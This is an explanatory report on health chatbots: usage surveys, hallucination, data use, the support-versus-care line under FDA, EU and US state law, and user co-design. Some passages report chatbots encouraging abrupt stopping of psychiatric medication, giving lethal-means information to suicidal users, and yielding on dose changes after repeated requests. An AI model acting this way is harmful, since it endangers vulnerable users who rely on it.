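# Safeguards for health chatbots: data protection, the line between support and care, and design with users

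## What health chatbots are and what the safeguards are for

A health chatbot is a conversational program that people use for questions about their own physical or mental health, whether or not its maker built it for that. Someone types or speaks a question about a rash, a blood test, a new prescription or a bad week, and the program replies in ordinary language, often when clinics are closed. The operator is the company, health system or public body that offers the chatbot and is responsible for it. Most safeguards are the operator's job, including deciding which data to keep and having a nurse on call when a user is in danger.

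### Four kinds of health chatbot

General assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answer questions on any subject, including health. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (July 2026) reports that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health. *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models* (Liu and Liu, 2026) cites an earlier company figure of 230 million. These are OpenAI's own counts, and OpenAI does not explain in the July announcement what it counts as a health question. The announcement also reports that OpenAI gave a group of early testers a separate health area inside ChatGPT. More than 70% of their health conversations took place outside it, because the questions came up while they were planning meals or doing something else. An operator that puts safeguards only in its product's health area would therefore miss most health conversations.

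Companies sell consumer wellness and mood apps for sleep, stress, loneliness or low mood. A user may check in every evening and leave behind months of private information. Yam (2026) reported in *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* that more Americans think chatbots hurt than help people who use them for social and mental health support, and that views differed by age and race.

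Hospitals, clinics and insurers run their own chatbots to book appointments, prepare patients for a procedure, check symptoms or follow up after discharge. The operator may hold the user's medical record and employ the user's doctor, so a user can reasonably assume that somebody at the clinic reads what they type, though often nobody does.

Public health information bots serve a whole population and have little information about any one person. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the World Health Organization (WHO) ran one on WhatsApp, and the US Centers for Disease Control had a self-checker on its website. Many bots of that period relied on curated, consistent text and used little AI, which limited the questions they could answer and the mistakes they could make.

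### Who uses them, and what they do next

US surveys show that use has grown fast, though they measure different things. The Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026 and found that 34% ever use a chatbot for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter of all adults do so to work out what is causing symptoms, 20% to understand lab results and 15% to decide whether to see a doctor. The health policy organisation KFF (2026) found that 29% of adults consult AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. Fierce Healthcare's *AI chatbot use for health information up 16% from 2024* covers a third survey, by the venture fund Rock Health, in which the share of users doubled from 16% to 32% in about a year. The 16% in the headline is the rise in percentage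 points. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* found the largest increases among first-time users and adults aged 45 and over.

In the Pew survey, 47% of users called the information extremely or very helpful and only 5% found it unhelpful. What people do with the answers matters more for safety. Gallup found that 14% of recent users had skipped a visit to a healthcare provider in the previous 30 days because of AI advice, which it projects to about 14 million US adults. Some of these people needed the visit and others did not, but a survey cannot separate them. Many people also consult only the chatbot. In a KFF poll, 58% of those who had used AI for physical health advice later followed up with a doctor or other provider, but only 42% of those who had used it for mental health followed up with a mental health professional.

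### How a language model produces an answer

Today's general assistants, and many specialised products, run on a large language model, a program containing billions of adjustable numbers. Its developer trains it to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to make the actual next piece more probable. Further training on sample answers and on ratings of the model's replies trains it to respond to questions and follow instructions. When a user writes something, the model uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next piece, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

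Suppose a user asks for the usual starting dose of metformin, the common first medicine for type 2 diabetes. The model very probably gets it right, because the training text contains that fact many times. But if the user has severe kidney disease, which rules metformin out, and does not mention it, the chatbot will give the same fluent answer unless it checks for this, and the answer will be wrong for this person. On a rare drug interaction, where there is little training text, the most probable continuation may be a warning or a study that does not exist. Researchers call such invented content hallucination. The model produces true and false sentences by the same process, so readers cannot judge whether a sentence is true by how fluent it is.

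Developers have reduced the problem with models that can search for sources and work through a question at length before answering, and that ask for missing facts more often. OpenAI reports that every model in its GPT-5.6 family beat its predecessor on HealthBench Professional, a test of difficult health tasks, but adds that ChatGPT can still make mistakes. Exact error rates for ordinary health conversations are hard to find. Liu and Liu cite a 2025 evaluation of clinical summaries that identified hallucinations in 1.47% of outputs and clinically significant omissions in 3.45%, and they warn that summarising a document is a more constrained task than open conversation. Omissions deserve more attention than they usually get, because a patient has no way to notice a missing warning. Users' confidence is not much protection either. KFF found that 69% of monthly AI users trust themselves to tell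 true health information from false when it comes from AI, compared with 51% of people who use AI occasionally or never, but the poll did not test whether either group could.

Safeguards can also weaken over a long conversation. The model keeps no memory from one reply to the next, so at each turn the product sends it the conversation again, or a shortened version, usually with the operator's instructions at the top. If those instructions take up 300 words, they are most of the text at the first question and about 2% of it after 15,000 words of talk. They are still there, but far more of the text now reflects the user's mood, assumptions and repeated requests. The text also includes the model's earlier replies, so a mistake in the fifth becomes part of what it uses to write the sixth. Liu and Liu note that plausible medical errors can compound over several exchanges into real decisions. A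 chatbot that declines to adjust a dose when a tester asks once may therefore do it for a user who asks repeatedly over a long conversation.

### Three failures

The safeguards are there to prevent three things.

An operator, or a company it shares data with, may use a person's words against their wishes. For example, a woman might tell a mood app that she has hardly slept since a miscarriage, then see advertising that reflects it. Liu and Liu write that, outside regulated clinical settings, companies may combine conversations with device and consumer data and reuse them for advertising, profiling or sale through data brokers. No single default for data sharing will suit everybody, because people's wishes differ. Among the chatbot health users in the Pew survey, 29% would be extremely or very comfortable sharing personal health information with a chatbot, and 26% would be not too or not at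 all comfortable.

A user may also mistake support for care. Support means information, encouragement and help in finding services, without diagnosing or treating the individual. Care means diagnosis, treatment or clinical advice for an individual, which the law normally reserves to licensed people or approved devices. For example, a man might ask whether his new tablets could be making him dizzy, get a warm and knowledgeable reply, and halve the dose because he believes something like a professional has looked at his case. Liu and Liu point to more serious case reports, in which chatbots encouraged users to stop psychiatric medication abruptly, which risks withdrawal or relapse. A chatbot's sympathetic tone makes it pleasant to use but adds to the confusion, because people tend to take it as a sign of professional responsibility.

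The most serious failure is when a chatbot doesn't connect a person in danger with someone who can help. For example, a user describes chest pain spreading down the left arm and asks for a breathing exercise, and the chatbot gives them one. Liu and Liu cite evaluations in which some therapy-oriented chatbots gave information about lethal means without recognising that the user was suicidal. This failure can happen either because the chatbot misjudges the urgency or because it recognises the danger but displays a telephone number that nobody answers.

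### Autonomy, and what safeguards cost

Autonomy is a user's ability to make informed choices about their health, their data and whom they involve. All three failures damage it, because people cannot choose well if they are wrong about who reads their messages or what sort of advice they are getting. The remedies for these failures can also damage autonomy.

A chatbot that stores no data cannot compare this month's blood sugar with last month's, which is a loss for users who want that comparison. Limiting a chatbot to support rather than care also has drawbacks, mostly for people with few alternatives. KFF found that 19% of those who used AI for health information gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason, and 18% gave the lack of a regular one. Telling them to ask a doctor helps them little. Passing a user to a person can override the user's wishes most directly, particularly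 if the operator alerts someone without asking. In the Pew survey, 18% of adults said they use chatbots for health information they are uncomfortable talking about. If those people come to expect that writing frankly will lead the operator to alert a stranger, some will stop doing so, and the chatbot will then miss the danger it was meant to catch.

Liu and Liu want operators to correct the illusion that a friendly chatbot comes with clinical oversight or legal protection, while preserving meaningful choice for users. This aim is reasonable, but it is enough to decide few cases. Telling users plainly that no clinician reads the chat has no downside for them and helps with every later decision, but only the likelihood and severity of harm can justify calling an ambulance against their will.

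### Where the proposals came from

Much of this had been written down before language models reached the public. In January 2020 the World Economic Forum began a project on health chatbots called RESET, for Reveal, Escalate, Substitute, Explain and Track. Chatbots then spread to health websites around the world during the pandemic, and by December the Forum's *Chatbots RESET* (2020) had expanded the five verbs into ten principles and 75 recommended actions. The principles include data protection, human agency, transparency and accountability. The actions are more practical and include a robust hand-off for when the AI fails, a retention policy for conversations, and a way for the human who takes over to read what the user has already written.

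The framework also grades chatbots from Type I to Type IV, by how serious the health condition is and how much the chatbot's output weighs in the decision, and it makes each action optional, suggested or required for each type. The grading is now dated because it puts medicine dosage and drug interactions in Type I, the lowest risk, alongside office hours and appointments. That is defensible for a bot that retrieves an approved leaflet, but much less so for a model that composes an answer about one person's tablets. The whole framework was voluntary. HTN's *Report on chatbot triage tool in Rwanda released* (2022) describes a November 2021 pilot with a tool from Babylon Health, which was part of an attempt to build what the programme called "soft governance".

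WHO's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2024), released in January, covers the newer large multimodal models, which accept one or more kinds of input, such as text or images, and can produce output of other kinds. MLO's *WHO releases AI ethics and governance guidance for large multi-modal models* counts over 40 recommendations in the guidance. The five applications it covers are diagnosis, patients' own use (for instance, to investigate symptoms), clerical work, education and research. RESET had mostly assumed that a provider stood between the developer and the patient, but a person could now go straight to a general model. The WHO gave governments the primary responsibility for setting standards, according to a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie (2024). It also warned, in a passage quoted by Arab News, that as these models spread through medicine, "errors,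 misuse and ultimately harm to individuals are inevitable".

Liu and Liu's more recent framework builds on this earlier work. They are unusually open about the basis for their proposals, separating those that rest on evidence from those that rest on ethical commitments and from designs whose effects nobody has yet tested prospectively. They say that together the proposals reduce risk but do not guarantee safety.

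### An invented example

A hypothetical health system offers a chatbot to adults with type 2 diabetes and low mood, which often occur together. The chatbot explains blood sugar readings, helps users prepare questions for their next appointment and talks with them about how they are coping. Although a clinic runs it, it functions as a mood app for much of the day.

This invented chatbot has 50,000 users a month, who hold four conversations each, or 200,000 in all. Of those users, 100 a month, or one in 500, are at acute risk, meaning that they could come to serious harm within hours or days. If each of them reveals the danger in only one conversation, that is one conversation in 2,000. Staff who read every conversation at three minutes each would need 10,000 hours a month, the work of more than 60 full-time employees. The health system will therefore have to rely on software to find most of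 the 100, and that software will also scan the messages of the other 49,900 users.

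## Deciding whether the chatbot gives support or care

The health system in the invented example must decide early whether its diabetes chatbot will give support or care. The decision affects which rules apply, how much evidence the health system needs, and whether it can offer the chatbot at all in some US states. Statutes rarely use those two words. Device regulators ask whether the software is a medical device, and state licensing authorities ask whether somebody is offering therapy without a licence. Both consider first what the operator says the chatbot is for, then what it does in conversation, and finally how much harm a wrong answer could cause.

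### Purpose, behaviour and harm

Under European law, whether software is a medical device depends on its intended purpose, meaning what the operator says and shows it is for. Regulators then assess this for themselves. Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues (2026) illustrate the rule in *Reaching the last mile?* with two identical wooden sticks, one a food accessory because it goes in an ice lolly, the other a medical device because it is for holding down a patient's tongue. US law has a similar concept, intended use. Advertisements and the user interface count as well as the official label, so a homepage promise to "get your blood sugar under control" can undo a cautious disclaimer.

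The same sentence can count as support in one product and care in another. In an example from Marsfeldt and colleagues, telling users to take a daily walk is wellness advice in an app for the general public but may count as therapy in a chatbot that helps stroke survivors recover movement.

Marsfeldt and colleagues explain that a few odd replies do not change a chatbot's legal status, but repeated departures from its stated purpose can lead regulators to reassess it. If a chatbot plays several roles, regulators usually judge it by the riskiest one that the operator intends. In the United States, the law firm Hall Render likewise advises companies to look beyond their intended-use statements to realistic outputs and the clinical setting (*FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight*, 2026). Because a language model will try to answer almost anything, assessing one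 means reading test conversations as well as the marketing copy.

Once software counts as a medical device, how strict the rules are depends mostly on how much harm it could cause. A chatbot that gives the wrong insulin dose can put a user in hospital the same night, while one that gives the wrong fibre content for lentils causes little trouble.

### What the FDA leaves alone

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States. Under federal law, software is a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating, curing, mitigating or preventing disease. In 2016 Congress took some software out of that definition, including programs that encourage a healthy lifestyle and are unrelated to disease. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), a guidance document of 6 January, explains how the agency applies this exception. It also states more broadly that the FDA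 does not intend to examine low-risk wellness products, even to find out whether they are devices.

The guidance covers two groups of claims. An operator may talk about sleep, stress, fitness or weight without mentioning any disease. It may also name a chronic disease if the medical profession generally accepts the link with healthy habits and the claim is worded as "may help to reduce the risk of" or "may help living well with" the disease. The FDA's examples include a product that mentions type 2 diabetes and promotes enough sleep, a balanced diet and a healthy weight. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises Congress, software that does not mention disease is outside the definition of a device. Software with disease-related lifestyle claims depends on enforcement discretion, which means that the FDA chooses not to act but could later do so.

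The FDA does not extend this tolerance to products for diagnosing, screening, monitoring or managing a disease, or to products whose output people use for treatment decisions such as medication dosing. It is particularly strict about products that use a sensor to estimate body values such as blood glucose. These products may tell a user that seeing a professional might help, but they may not name a disease, call the reading abnormal or recommend treatment.

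A wellness product must also be low risk, and the test for this fits chatbots badly. The FDA asks whether the product pierces the skin, whether it is implanted, and whether it involves a technology that could endanger people without specific controls, such as a laser. A chatbot is neither invasive nor implanted. The third question could in principle cover a program that gives harmful advice, but the examples in the guidance are all physical: sunlamps, implants, lasers, nerve stimulators and blood sampling. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that neither this guidance nor the companion guidance issued the same day specifically mentions artificial intelligence.

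That companion, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), does not exempt patient chatbots. It concerns software that helps health professionals make decisions, which can be exempt from device rules if, among other conditions, it supports the professional's judgement and lets them check the basis for each recommendation. Patients usually cannot make that check. The CITI Program, a training provider, says decision support for patients and caregivers generally counts as a device.

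General assistants have had more regulatory freedom. Pharmaceutical Executive (2026) quotes Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, as saying of tools that simply provide information, such as ChatGPT and Google, that "we're not going to outrun that lion". He added that the agency would still guard against major safety concerns. A clinic's diabetes chatbot can therefore face stricter rules than a general assistant that gives the same answer, because the clinic has said what its chatbot is for.

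### The FDA's two-axis proposal

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper of 18 August 2026, covers the harder cases. It asked 26 questions, and the agency took comments until 19 October. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance and changes no policy, but it gives operators a sign of how the agency may reason later.

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) proposes placing each function of a device on a grid. One axis measures how far the function acts on its own, in four steps: giving information without directing anyone, directing the user towards an action, taking action under a clinician's supervision, and acting with full autonomy. The other axis measures how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

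Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a consultancy's account, includes the FDA's examples. Advice on hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy is low on the grid. Advice on whether to go to an emergency department with chest pain and advice on adjusting basal (long-acting) insulin are both high, even though the program only supplies words. Severity can outweigh what the program does. Among programs that act by themselves, one that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

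Hall Render reports that the FDA treats directiveness as a continuum, with an output becoming more directive as it becomes more specific, personal or action-oriented, even without words like "recommend" or "should". The FDA also notes that adding "talk to your doctor" may not make a reply that directs action any less directive. If the invented chatbot wrote, "People with morning readings like yours often do better with a smaller supper," most users would read that as an instruction, even though it isn't phrased as one.

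According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is considering whether functions for patients carry greater risk than the same functions for clinicians, because patients may be less able to judge whether an answer is reliable. In its discussion paper, the agency also asks about conversations that begin with general information and become more directive turn by turn.

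Lenz likens the grid to the international standard for device risk management, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. The comparison is only partly right, because how independently a program acts mainly determines whether anybody has a chance to catch its mistakes. It does not determine how often the program is wrong, since a chatbot that only gives information can be wrong every day.

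The grid also doesn't settle whether a chatbot is a medical device, which is the question most operators will ask first. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA leaves open which generative functions are devices and how positions on the grid correspond to the existing Classes I to III, which run from low to high risk. The FDA also mentions testing and monitoring but doesn't specify how much each position would require. Guidance could be a long way off. Covington recalls that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and that the key guidance documents followed years later.

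### How design changes a chatbot's class in the EU

The EU's Medical Device Regulation sorts medical software into four classes, mostly through its Rule 11. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in Class IIa by default. It is in Class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration in someone's health, and in Class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Other software with a medical purpose is generally in Class I, which the manufacturer can certify itself. From Class IIa upwards, an independent assessor called a notified body reviews the product's clinical evidence and quality management.

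Marsfeldt and colleagues worked out what this means for conversation design. Two design researchers drew up ten questions from their experience with a chatbot for stroke survivors in the Czech Republic and considered several answers to each. Four legal scholars then criticised the analysis over three rounds until the group agreed. The results are expert readings of the law, which regulators may not share, and the researchers warn against using the analysis as a compliance blueprint.

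A health chatbot can take four roles, with rising clinical authority. An assistant displays facts such as an appointment time or an entry in the user's record. An educator explains facts, for instance by answering "What is aphasia?" (a language disorder common after strokes). A coach encourages generally healthy behaviour. A clinical expert applies medical knowledge to one person, as in a reply to "Can I drink wine while on my stroke medication?" A chatbot that does this is generally Class IIa or higher, whatever its name or tone. The other three roles can stay outside the regulation, but only if the chatbot neither targets a patient group nor forms part of a clinical pathway. A hospital that hands out a purely educational chatbot at discharge should therefore assume that the regulation applies.

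An educational chatbot can cross from support into care if its replies guide the user's actions directly enough. Stating that facial drooping and arm weakness may indicate a stroke is education. A chatbot built to assess a user's own symptoms and tell that user to seek emergency care is performing triage, which is a medical purpose. Standard advice to consult a clinician does not turn support into care. The distinction can be very fine. A chatbot may show that the record lists a tablet at noon, but if it corrects a user who thinks the tablet is for the morning, it influences treatment. Once replies like these bring a chatbot under the regulation, it is at least Class IIa even with human oversight, though meaningful review may keep it out of a higher class.

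A proactive chatbot sends messages before the user asks. Unsolicited advice alone does not make a chatbot a medical device. A daily exercise tip that is the same for everyone is unlikely to bring the chatbot under the regulation. A message based on a user's known condition, such as a reminder to take medicine for high blood pressure, is highly likely to do so, as is a prediction that the user's prescription is about to run out.

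Marsfeldt and colleagues think that a general health chatbot may stay outside the regulation if its developer can guarantee that personal details users volunteer in free text do not affect the replies. Developers would struggle to guarantee this, because a language model uses the whole conversation to compose each answer.

The choice of safeguards also affects a chatbot's device class. Marsfeldt and colleagues consider a chatbot whose questionnaire asks about self-harm. Showing a standard message with a crisis line in response generally does not make the chatbot a device. If it alerts a clinician automatically, it probably becomes Class IIb, and if it gives crisis counselling itself, it may reach Class III. A drawback of drawing the line by function is that an operator can face a heavier approval process for adding a feature that might save someone.

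The underlying technology affects how hard approval is to get more than whether it is needed. A manufacturer can check every reply of a scripted chatbot in advance, which is impossible with a model that writes freely. Marsfeldt and colleagues report that Prof. Valmed, a chatbot for diagnostic and treatment decisions that retrieves answers from approved documents, obtained Class IIb certification. They knew of no purely generative model that had been certified.

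The EU's AI Act adds further duties. A medical device in Class IIa or higher that uses AI is automatically high-risk, so its provider must manage risks, keep logs and arrange human oversight, and the assessment is combined with the device review. Chatbots in Class I or outside the device rules usually count as limited-risk, and their providers mainly have to tell users that they are talking to AI. Under the 2024 text of the Act, the high-risk duties for medical devices start on 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them by up to a year, so an operator should confirm the date in force before planning a launch.

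### State laws on AI therapy

US states license therapists, and several have used that power to restrict AI therapy. Illinois passed its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act in August 2025. The Act forbids any person or company to offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed therapists may use AI for administrative and supplementary work, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions on its own or hold therapeutic conversations with clients. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. The Act defines therapy broadly, as services that diagnose, treat or improve a person's mental health. Self-help and educational materials are exempt if they are open to the public and do not claim to be therapy.

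Nevada's Assembly Bill 406, which took effect in July 2025, targets AI companies more directly. They may not claim or imply that their systems can provide professional mental or behavioural health care, and they may not offer systems programmed to provide what would count as such care if a person provided it. The maximum penalty is $15,000 per violation. Licensed providers may use AI for administrative tasks but not to treat patients directly.

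*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) adds Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont, as of November 2026. Such counts depend on the definition of a ban, because a state can forbid the service, forbid the claim to be a therapist, or only require a notice. An operator with users in several states needs to check whom each statute binds and what it exempts. FDA clearance would not by itself establish compliance, because it covers the product, while these laws govern who may deliver therapy.

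### The invented chatbot in three versions

The health system could build the hypothetical chatbot in three ways. The explaining version describes diabetes and low mood in general terms. The log-reading version looks at the user's glucose readings and suggests a next step. The treating version changes an insulin dose or treats depression, and the table lists these two separately because the law handles them very differently. The classifications are the most likely readings of the rules, but no regulator has ruled on them.

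| What the chatbot does | FDA policy now | FDA's proposed grid | EU | Illinois and Nevada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains diabetes and low mood in general | Outside active oversight if claims stay with education and healthy habits | Low, if the grid applies at all | Probably a Class I device, because a clinic offers it to its patients; limited-risk AI | Diabetes unaffected; talk about mood is safest as public education |
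| Reads the glucose log and suggests a next step | Probably a device if the step concerns managing diabetes | Directs action; severity depends on the step | Class IIa, or IIb if a wrong step could cause serious harm; high-risk AI | Unaffected, unless it does the same with a mood diary to improve mental health |
| Changes an insulin dose | Device, with a Class II precedent | High | Class IIb or III; high-risk AI | Unaffected by the therapy laws |
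| Treats depression | Device that needs authorisation | High | Up to Class III; high-risk AI | Forbidden |

The explaining version can probably run in the United States without any FDA review, but the EU may treat it differently. A clinic there that gives the same text to its own diabetes patients has made it part of their care, so the health system should expect device rules to apply, though probably those for the lowest class. In Illinois, the main legal risk is the chatbot's conversations about how users are coping. An article on low mood is education, but a nightly conversation intended to make one person feel better comes close to the state's definition of therapy.

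If the chatbot reads patients' logs, much depends on the next step it suggests. "A walk after supper may help you live well with diabetes" is close to the FDA's permitted claims. "Your fasting readings have been too high for a week, so ask the clinic to review your insulin" interprets the readings and prompts a clinical action, which puts it on the device side. Some companies already work near this boundary. MedTech Dive reports that the sensor maker Dexcom added a generative AI feature that turns glucose data into personalised wellness recommendations, and that Dexcom said the feature needed no premarket submission. A hospital would find that harder to argue for a chatbot used by people already diagnosed with diabetes.

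There is a US precedent for apps that adjust medication doses. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc explains why the agency cleared the app as equivalent to an earlier insulin product. UpDoc is a Class II, prescription-only device for adults with type 2 diabetes. A clinician chooses the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose targets and the adjustment algorithm. The patient reports readings by voice or text and receives instructions that the software computes from that plan. The FDA relied on usability studies and software documentation, and the summary lists no clinical study.

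According to *The Weekly Inference*, published by the law firm Steptoe, UpDoc calls its app the first FDA-cleared medical software with patient-facing language models. Steptoe adds that the model handles only the conversation, while a fixed algorithm sets the dose. The US health department nevertheless told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised any generative AI device. The FDA probably based its decision on the dosing algorithm, since its summary mentions a "conversation service" but no language model. The lesson for the invented health system is to leave dose calculations to a fixed algorithm, because a language model that chose the dose itself would have no such precedent.

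Steptoe counts more than 1,200 AI devices with FDA authorisation and none for mental health. In November 2025 the FDA asked its advisers about a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with major depression. According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), the committee expected the chatbot to give people earlier and broader access to therapy, especially in rural and under-resourced areas. It wanted a clinician to evaluate each patient before prescribing the chatbot, partly because metabolic conditions can contribute to psychiatric symptoms. This concern is relevant to people with diabetes. Members were more comfortable with using the chatbot for mild symptoms than for moderate to severe depression.

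Companies have one narrow way to test such a product before authorisation. MedTech Dive describes an FDA pilot that lets companies collect real-world data while exempt from premarket requirements. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

### Loopholes and bans

Critics of the American approach think the wellness label lets companies sell care as support. The *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), from the research institute Data & Society, argues that many developers deliberately choose words like "wellness" or "companionship" to avoid device rules, while users still treat the products as mental health tools. Marsfeldt and colleagues cite a survey that supports this view. It covered 1,055 customised health chatbots in September 2024, and 59% of them took on the role of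 a medical expert, with titles such as "Doctor" or "Therapist" in the name or description. None had approval from EU, US or Australian device regulators. The survey did not measure how many users came to harm, but it shows that claims and labels often do not match.

The critics are right about how the loophole works. The FDA's wellness policy depends mainly on what an operator claims, and its risk test focuses on physical hazards such as needles and lasers. But regulating every health conversation as a device would have drawbacks too. Marsfeldt and colleagues point out that an ordinary phone alarm helps people take their medicine without any certification, and that some chatbots may do more good if they remain general wellbeing tools.

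Opponents of strict bans worry about people who have no therapist to go to. KFF's polling found that cost and the lack of a regular provider already push some people towards AI, and the patient in the FDA committee's scenario had repeatedly refused therapy but was willing to try software. A ban may also steer people towards general assistants, because it is easiest to enforce against products that openly offer therapy, which authorities could also test and license. A study quoted in MedTech Dive found that nearly a quarter of language model users had used one for mental health. People who saw a licensed therapist instead would probably benefit from a ban, but those who took the same troubles to a general assistant might lose whatever safeguards the specialised product had.

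The two objections apply to different rules. Forbidding a chatbot to pose as a therapist, as Nevada does, closes part of the loophole and takes almost nothing away from users. A ban on the service itself deprives them of more, and is easiest to justify for moderate to severe depression, where a wrong reply can be fatal, and hardest for mild low mood in places with long waiting lists. Rules that depended on the chatbot's function and the severity of the condition, as the FDA's grid would, could treat these cases differently.

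The invented health system could sensibly start with the explaining version, let users view their glucose log without commentary, and seek device approval before the chatbot begins to interpret the log. Marsfeldt and colleagues recommend consulting legal experts at least twice, after setting the requirements and after producing a design. The second review is meant to catch small additions that may change the product's legal status without the developer noticing, such as a message that a user's metformin is about to run out.

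## Involving future users in the design

Lawyers and doctors can tell the invented health system what its diabetes chatbot may say, but not how its replies will sound to users. *Co-Designing AI For Mental Health Support With Young Adults of Color (YOC)* (Jeon, Bunyi and colleagues, 2026) describes an Asian student in the United States whom ChatGPT advised to confide in a friend. The student objected that this assumed "a culture where mental health is easy to talk about", though a clinician checking the reply for medical errors would probably have approved it.

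In participatory design, future users share in decisions about a product as well as giving opinions on it. Project teams use the term loosely, so it helps to ask what users could change in a given project, and when.

### Consultation, workshops and seats

In a consultation, the operator asks people for their views and then decides alone. Focus groups, surveys and usability tests usually work this way. They are cheap and good at finding faults, but participants cannot stop a decision that the operator has already made.

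The focus groups on the WHO's S.A.R.A.H. are an example of consulting users after release. S.A.R.A.H. is a talking avatar that gives advice on diet, stress and tobacco, and the WHO launched it in March 2024 as a research prototype. *AI chatbots for promoting healthy habits* (van Kolfschooten, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2025) describes how 25 people aged 16 to 23 tried it in Rotterdam about a year later, when it was already public and subject to three organisations' privacy policies. They found its answers too general, long and repetitive. The avatar encourages users to switch on their camera and microphone, and the feeling that it was "watching" and "listening" discouraged participants from engaging fully. They were also frustrated when it would not answer questions about its own privacy safeguards. These findings are descriptive and not based on a formal thematic analysis. The focus groups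 took place too late to prevent the poor decision about the camera. Ordinary users had even less influence, since they could fill in a general feedback survey but had no clear way to report a harmful answer.

In a co-design workshop, users make and alter the design using sketches, storyboards or mock-ups, and sometimes vote on it. Workshops can change features, wording and the order of questions, but they rarely change the budget, the choice of language model or the intended purpose, because these are normally decided before users are invited. The chatbot also continues to change after the workshops end.

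A user with a seat in governance sits on the board, steering group or research team that runs the project, and can influence priorities, question safety reports and object to a release. This role is poorly suited to details such as the phrasing of a reminder, and after a year on a board the user knows far more than a new user does.

Members of the public have decision-making roles in a British project to write a safety guide for people who take health questions to general assistants. *Building The Health Chatbot Users' Guide* (Khair, Kale and colleagues, 2026) announced the project in February. Three public co-investigators and a public steering group set its direction, partly so that the guide will suit all ages and reading levels (University of Birmingham, *World-first safety guide for public use of AI health chatbots*). The guide had not been drafted at the time of the announcement (*Building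 the First Evidence-Based Safety Guide for Health AI Chatbots*, 2026), and the project is due to end in March 2027 (University of Birmingham, *The Health Chatbot Users' Guide*, project record). It is too early to judge what difference the public members have made.

Consultation is by far the most common way of involving future users in design. *Engagement of people with lived experience in the design and development* (Fisher, Jervis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 29 studies of digital mental health tools that people with lived experience, meaning patients and those who support them, had helped to develop. Twenty-six of the studies consulted these people, thirteen worked with them directly and repeatedly, for instance in a series of workshops, and four treated them as equal partners. Many studies did more than one of these. People with lived experience led none of the projects. The reviewers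 classified each study by what participants had actually done, because researchers sometimes write "codesign" when they mean consultation.

### How MARVIN's patient partners worked

MARVIN is a chatbot for people living with HIV that a team in Montreal began building in 2020. The original version gave scripted answers from approved clinical guidelines, and the team is now adding a language model. *Perspective on patient and non-academic partner engagement for the responsible integration* (Jaiswal, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail who decided what.

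The design of the chatbot MARVIN began with four two-hour focus groups of about five patients each. Conversations with patients showed that their main difficulty was taking medication consistently, and this determined MARVIN's main function. Patients and clinicians also identified when a chatbot would be most useful, such as between clinic visits, when it could send reminders, and before a trip abroad, when a patient needs to know another country's rules.

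A committee of patients, health professionals and researchers steered the design of the chatbot MARVIN. Patients attended three two-hour workshops, checked the content and voted on changes to the user experience. Between workshops, the committee met every two weeks. The team kept a log of decisions and offered patients co-authorship, partly to offset the researchers' greater power. Thirty people then used MARVIN for three weeks and reported on it in surveys and focus groups. The team had set minimum scores for usability and acceptability, and planned to revise and retest the chatbot if it fell short.

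MARVIN is now open to users around the clock. Participants in the follow-up study fill in a questionnaire every two months for a year, and they can flag inaccurate answers. A governance board discusses these reports along with weekly audits of the conversation logs. When Jaiswal and colleagues wrote their paper, the team was still setting up a separate board for the version with a language model.

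Patients formally voted on the user experience, while the research team decided when to retest or update the model. This division is reasonable, but it gave patients less say over the part of the product most likely to change. A "prompt-a-thon" scheduled for 2026 may help. Mixed teams totaling 60 to 80 people were to write and refine prompts for a children's version of MARVIN, and a jury was to score the replies on qualities such as clarity and cultural safety. The researchers intend to turn the scoring rubric into automated tests. If this works, the criteria that patients helped to set will still apply after the workshop.

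### Whom to recruit, and how to pay and protect them

The easiest people to recruit are those who already attend the clinic, like technology and have free time. MARVIN's early groups included too few women. Jaiswal and colleagues suspect that this was partly because recruitment relied on clinic referrals and on announcements by foundations and associations, and partly because participants had to use Facebook Messenger. They also note that very ill people and those caring for them have the least time for design meetings, a problem that better advertising will not solve.

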